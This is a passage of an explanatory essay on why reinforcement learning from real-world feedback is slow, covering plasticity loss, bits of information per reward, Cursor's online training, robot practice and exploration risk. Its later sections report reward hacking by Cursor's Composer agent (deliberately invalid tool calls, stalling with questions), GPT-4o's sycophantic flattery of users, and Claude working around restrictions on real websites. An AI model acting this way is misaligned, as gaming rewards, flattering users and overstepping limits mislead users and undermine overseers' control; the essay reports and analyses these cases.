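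Dohare and colleagues traced the problem to three changes inside the network. Some units stopped learning. Many units in such networks output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit whose input becomes negative for every example receives no more updates. The weights also grew larger, which makes each update relatively smaller, and the remaining units came to duplicate one another.

To preserve a network's ability to learn, continual backpropagation scores each unit by how much it contributes to the network's output. At regular intervals, it resets a tiny share of the least useful units, giving them new random input weights. A reset unit starts with no influence on the output, so the network's behaviour barely changes. The unit is then exempt from further resets for a while so that it has time to become useful. With this method, a network kept its ability to learn over thousands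 of tasks.

Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to this problem because the data changes whenever the policy does, even in a fixed environment. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot while repeatedly changing the friction of the floor. A standard PPO agent learned to walk well at first and then got much worse. Continual backpropagation combined with a penalty on large weights prevented most of the decline.

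The evidence for large language models is less direct. In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse after instruction fine-tuning than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to parameters becoming more sensitive to change, so that fine-tuning damages existing skills. This is different from being unable to learn new ones. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, accuracy was still rising after 5,000 steps when they kept entropy up, so loss of plasticity can't explain why the ordinary run stalled at step 1,000.

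One could test directly for plasticity loss by training an early and a late checkpoint from the same long run on the same unfamiliar material, using fixed examples so that neither has to explore. If the late checkpoint learned more slowly, it would have lost plasticity, regardless of its policy's entropy.

### What better engineering can fix

Majority-vote collapse follows most directly from the set-up, because the reward is highest when the model always gives the same answer to a question. A stronger optimiser only reaches that state faster. Better settings can delay the collapse, but preventing it on a large set of questions requires a reward that depends on something other than the model's current answers.

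Model collapse also results from replacing all earlier data with a finite sample in every generation. Developers can keep the old text instead, since it is cheap to store.

Entropy collapse is largely an engineering fault. Its speed depends on clipping limits and token weights, and modest changes to them have kept runs improving for thousands of steps. But part of it comes from the task. When the list of problems is fixed, a policy with one working method for each problem already earns the maximum reward. Training then gives no reward for keeping a second method unless designers reward variety or keep adding problems that need it.

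Loss of plasticity also looks like an engineering fault, since Dohare and colleagues largely fixed it by resetting a few units. They tested this method only on networks far smaller than today's language models. Loss of plasticity may matter little in a training run of a few weeks, after which developers start again with a new model, but it would matter much more for the agents Silver and Sutton describe, which learn from one stream of experience for years.

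## What happens when the feedback comes from the real world?

Proof checkers, games and simulators contain only what people built into them. The real world doesn't depend on anyone's model of it, so acting there can correct errors that a simulator, a judge and a training text all share. If the big world hypothesis is right, no agent will ever finish learning about the world, which makes it the best candidate for an environment that never runs out. But feedback from the real world is slow. AlphaGo Zero played more than a thousand games a minute during training, whereas a robot may take several minutes to fold one shirt, and testing whether a drug prevents a disease can take years.

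### How much one result can teach

An agent that learns only whether it passed or failed can gain no more information than the uncertainty it had about the result. If it succeeds with probability p, that uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In an essay on bits per sample for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares this with imitation, where the learner sees the right answer. If the learner gave that answer probability p, seeing it provides −log₂ p bits.

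| Success rate | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |

On a hard task, a learner gains almost nothing from a failed attempt, though it could learn a lot from a worked answer. Patel adds that, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. A learner that started from scratch would therefore spend most of its training succeeding so rarely that its results carried very little information. Self-play avoids this because an opponent of nearly equal strength keeps the success rate near 50%.

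Luck reduces the information further. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, measure how much a result O reveals about the policy Θ that produced it:

I(O; Θ) = H(O) − H(O | Θ)

Suppose a robot's policy is equally likely to be a good one that succeeds 90% of the time or a bad one that succeeds 10% of the time. Success and failure are then equally likely, so H(O) is 1 bit. Someone who knew the policy would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result, so the result provides only 0.53 bits of information about which policy it is. Engineers can remove much of this randomness from a simulator by restarting every attempt from an identical state, but they can't reset a customer's mood or a worn gripper in the same way.

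### When each attempt takes an hour

A robot that completes one attempt an hour, day and night, gets at most 24 bits of feedback a day if half its attempts succeed, and about 2 bits a day if 1% succeed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million scored answers. One robot would need about 600 years to make that many hour-long attempts, and a thousand robots would need about seven months.

Extra robots also don't shorten the wait for each result. If an attempt takes a month and the agent needs 100 rounds of training, each building on what it learned in the last, training takes more than eight years, however many copies of the agent work in parallel.

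Language models have a similar problem when tasks get longer, since they must finish writing an attempt before they receive a reward. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining, where each token can provide up to 16 bits of information at first, and about 3 bits once the model has learned to predict most text from its context. In reinforcement learning, a model may write over 10,000 tokens of reasoning to receive one bit. An agent working on a task that takes a person an hour and a half may write a million tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information to learn from for the same computation.

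These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. As a rough check on the pretraining figure, Ord divides GPT-4's estimated storage capacity by the number of tokens it trained on and gets about 3 bits per token.

### A bound and an experiment

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) derives the limit for policy gradients. Each rollout changes the parameters by

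G = (r − b) ∇ log π

where r is the reward and b the baseline. The gradient ∇ log π depends on what the agent did, and only the factor r − b depends on the unknown reward function R. By the data-processing inequality,

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(r − b) ≤ log₂ B

where B is the number of values that r − b can take. With two possible values, the update carries at most one bit about what the reward function favours, regardless of the size of the model or the length of the rollout.

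If a model learns so little information from training, a very small set of parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. In one run, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible add-on, with about 3 million parameters, learned as well as the full model did. In supervised training, LoRA fell behind when the dataset was too large for the add-on. These results fit the calculation, but they show only that these runs needed little capacity. A different algorithm might have learned more from the same attempts.

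The bound limits only what an agent can learn about the reward function. A rollout in a real environment also contains observations, which can carry far more than one bit of information about the world.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, at first agreed with Ord's reasoning but couldn't reconcile it with results. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand steps. It sometimes produces large gains within ten steps, while pretraining achieves almost nothing in that many.

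In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Millidge argues that relevance explains the difference. Most of the bits in pretraining are irrelevant to the task, whereas the single bit from a reward is entirely about success. Suppose a robot can grip a mug in eight ways, only one of which lets it hang the mug on a hook. Identifying that grip takes three bits, while a video of one attempt contains millions, nearly all about details such as the lighting and the table.

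Millidge supports this by observing that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than policy gradients, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. The comparison is imperfect, because imitation also discards the failures, which policy gradients use.

Ord accepts that bits differ in value, and gives the exact wording of a hasty internet comment as an example of information worth very little. He and Millidge also agree on an important limit. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning works only when the base model is already a few bits away from the desired behaviour, which is why developers first train models on text that resembles the task. Ord expects the shortage of information to reduce breadth, so that models become extremely good at what they practise but pick up fewer unplanned skills. The proofs of famous conjectures in late 2026 are consistent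 with this view, since mathematics is among the subjects that models practise most. If Ord is right, an agent in the real world would need slow practice again in each new job.

Ord also used OpenAI's published benchmark scores, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, to estimate that matching the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer takes about 10,000 times more training computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

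### Getting more out of each attempt

People learn more from what they observe along the way than from final outcomes. Patel points out that an entrepreneur whose company fails learns much more than the single bit that it failed, because she has watched how customers, employees and investors behaved. Robots could also learn from what they observe. Suppose a robot misses a socket, and the plug could have landed in any of 100 equally likely positions. The failure alone provides less than a bit, but a camera image of where the plug landed provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and shows which way the robot should correct.

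A standard policy gradient makes poor use of such images, because it reinforces or discourages the whole attempt according to the reward. An agent that also learns to predict its observations can learn from the images directly. Thinking Machines acknowledges that methods of this kind might extract much more from each rollout.

Another approach is to learn a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going at each moment. *π\*0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot that picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at the wrong angle and then can't insert it. The failure appears during insertion, but the grasp caused it. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 60% before the grasp, 20% after it and 10% after the first attempt to insert the holder. The 40-point drop identifies the grasp as the main mistake. This step-by-step feedback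 requires no extra measurement, because the value function is learned from earlier attempts.

Value functions have so far worked better for robots than for language models, where, according to Millidge, they do worse than simple policy gradients. For many tasks, scoring partial success is easier to set up than a value function. A score with 11 equally likely levels could provide up to 3.5 bits, instead of the 1 bit from a pass/fail result, if the levels reflect real progress.

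Developers can also replace a slow result with a prediction of it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose experiments in AI research. Scoring each proposal directly would require training another model, so a frozen language model predicts the gain instead, using records of real experiments. This takes less compute, but the predictor is a learned simulator of research, and its errors can mislead the proposer just as a wrong prediction about ice can mislead a driving agent.

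### Learning from users

A popular product makes up for slow feedback by collecting it from many people at once. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. The model learns from which suggestions people accept and reject. Even if every request led to a suggestion and a full bit of feedback, the total would be only 50 megabytes a day, but those 400 million results would be about 75 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero received in its whole training run.

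Cursor updates all the weights of its coding agent, Composer, from users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With this training, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains for a model that was already good, and the comparison doesn't show how long such gains could continue.

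The agent also found two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make invalid tool requests on purpose, such as a broken command to read a file, when it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor's software originally discarded any example that contained an invalid request. Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded one has no effect, so training favours the invalid request. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

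In the other case, the agent put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward never gave the agent enough reason to stop asking and edit. The share of responses containing edits dropped steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users have work to finish and will object. That is plausible for code that doesn't run. Feedback currently arrives within an hour, but they expect it to become rarer and clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge finished work.

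### An update that users liked

Users don't always object to behaviour that is bad for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial but together probably made a model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

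OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. The user trial wasn't an independent check, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Short-term feedback is plentiful but misleading. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, though it is slower to measure and the data is scarcer and noisier. Whether someone is glad six months later that they left their job depends on much besides a chatbot's advice. In Furuta and colleagues' terms, more of the uncertainty in the result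 is luck, so each result provides less information about the policy.

### Robots that practise

Robots can get feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a cable is in its socket. Their training usually starts from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Models trained only by imitation are often unreliable, because a small error can put the robot in a situation that its training examples didn't cover, where it makes a larger error.

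Physical Intelligence trained its model π\*0.6 on the robot's own attempts and on corrections from people who took over when it made a mistake. Success rates rose above 90% on most tasks, and successful completions per hour more than doubled on some of the hardest. One robot made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. In each round, the company restarted training from the original pretrained model with all the data collected so far, because continuing from the latest version risked gradual drift.

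Physical Intelligence's later method, described in *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), trains only a small network on top of a frozen model. With it, a robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster from 15 minutes of practice data. Half of its final attempts were faster than any demonstration by a person controlling the robot remotely. The robot thus went beyond the examples it had imitated, though only in one short movement. The session took two hours, including other delays and the time people spent resetting the scene between attempts.

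*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the resetting by letting the robot choose a next task that it can start from where the last one left things. If it has just put a cube in a bowl, it can practise taking the cube out. A vision-language model identifies which of eight tasks are possible and compares pictures from before and after each attempt to decide whether it succeeded. The system weights each task by 1 minus its recent success rate, so a task at 30% gets seven times as much practice as one at 90%.

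In a representative run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and people had to step in 30 times, mostly because it had dropped an object in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Averaged over five runs, the success rate as judged by people rose from 55% to 71.9%. The 456 results contained at most 57 bytes of information, which illustrates how much a few relevant bits can do. But the robot also learned from 400 initial demonstrations and from the observations and movements recorded during its attempts.

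The weighting would work badly on a task the robot could never do, because the system would choose that task most often and learn almost nothing from it. Fang and colleagues avoid this by starting with tasks the model can already do some of the time. They acknowledge that the fixed list of eight tasks limits what the robot can practise.

### Experiments as feedback

A laboratory could supply facts that nobody knows yet, which household practice rarely does. In the next two examples, though, the results update the system's memory but not its model's weights.

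*LabEvolver* (2026) describes an agent for chemical and biological laboratories that adapts its actions to the current state of the experiment and stores experience for later ones, all without training the model. *VLRLA* (2026) applies a similar principle to robots by having the model read a record of earlier attempts and rewards before it acts.

| System | Source of feedback | What changes |
|---|---|---|
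| Composer | Users' reactions | All the model's weights |
| π\*0.6 | Robot attempts and human corrections | The model's weights |
| Ethernet robot | Robot attempts, with optional human corrections | A small added network |
| Robot with eight tasks | Before-and-after pictures judged by a model | A small added network |
| *VLRLA* | Rewards from earlier attempts | The record the model reads |
| *LabEvolver* | The state of laboratory experiments | Stored experience and plans |

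An agent's notes count as part of the agent, so recording an experiment can raise the limit set by the data-processing inequality as well as changing the weights can. Notes are also easier to correct than weights. However, the agent can use only the notes it retrieves and reads, and its skill at interpreting them stays the same without further training.

Much of the difficulty is still in carrying out the experiment. *Labference* (2026) tested two robot policies on a weighing task, with 50 attempts each. One chose the required weight in 20% of attempts and completed the task in 16%, while the other chose it in 18% and completed the task in 8%. If a robot picks up the wrong weight, the failure provides no evidence about the scientific idea being tested. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a study of agents operating an atomic-force microscope, in which good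 answers to questions about the field did not reliably lead to competent laboratory work.

### What exploration can cost

An agent can crash a car a million times in a simulator, but its exploration in the real world has to stay within what other people can tolerate. If one attempt in 100,000 caused a serious accident, a run of 456 attempts would have about a 0.5% chance of causing one, and a run of 5.3 million would cause about 53.

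Showing that an action is safe also takes a long time. To be 95% confident that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 attempts, engineers need about 30,000 attempts without one. If each attempt took an hour, one robot would need more than three years, and the engineers would have to start again if training changed the policy enough to make the old evidence irrelevant.

Designers therefore restrict what an agent can try. The eight tasks in the experiment by Fang and colleagues come in pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. The added network can make only limited corrections to the frozen model's movements, and the robot uses a correction only when it predicts an improvement. These limits help protect the robot and its skills, but they also keep its behaviour close to what it can already do. Many important actions cannot be undone. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?*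 gives the example of a web agent that wrongly submits a form, deletes data or sends a message.

Such errors can affect people who never agreed to take part. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The suspension did not cover training, where the problem could be worse because an agent makes many more attempts and may be rewarded for a successful workaround.

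Practising in built environments avoids these harms but again raises the question of how much an agent's skills carry over to the real world. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion hosted by Patel in September 2026, Millidge described a future in which AI masters every environment people build for it but still falls short in the real world. He thinks this is unlikely, because skills learned through reinforcement learning already transfer to some extent. Where they don't, an agent has to learn from real attempts. It would learn most from attempts whose results nobody can predict, which means nobody can predict whether they are safe either.
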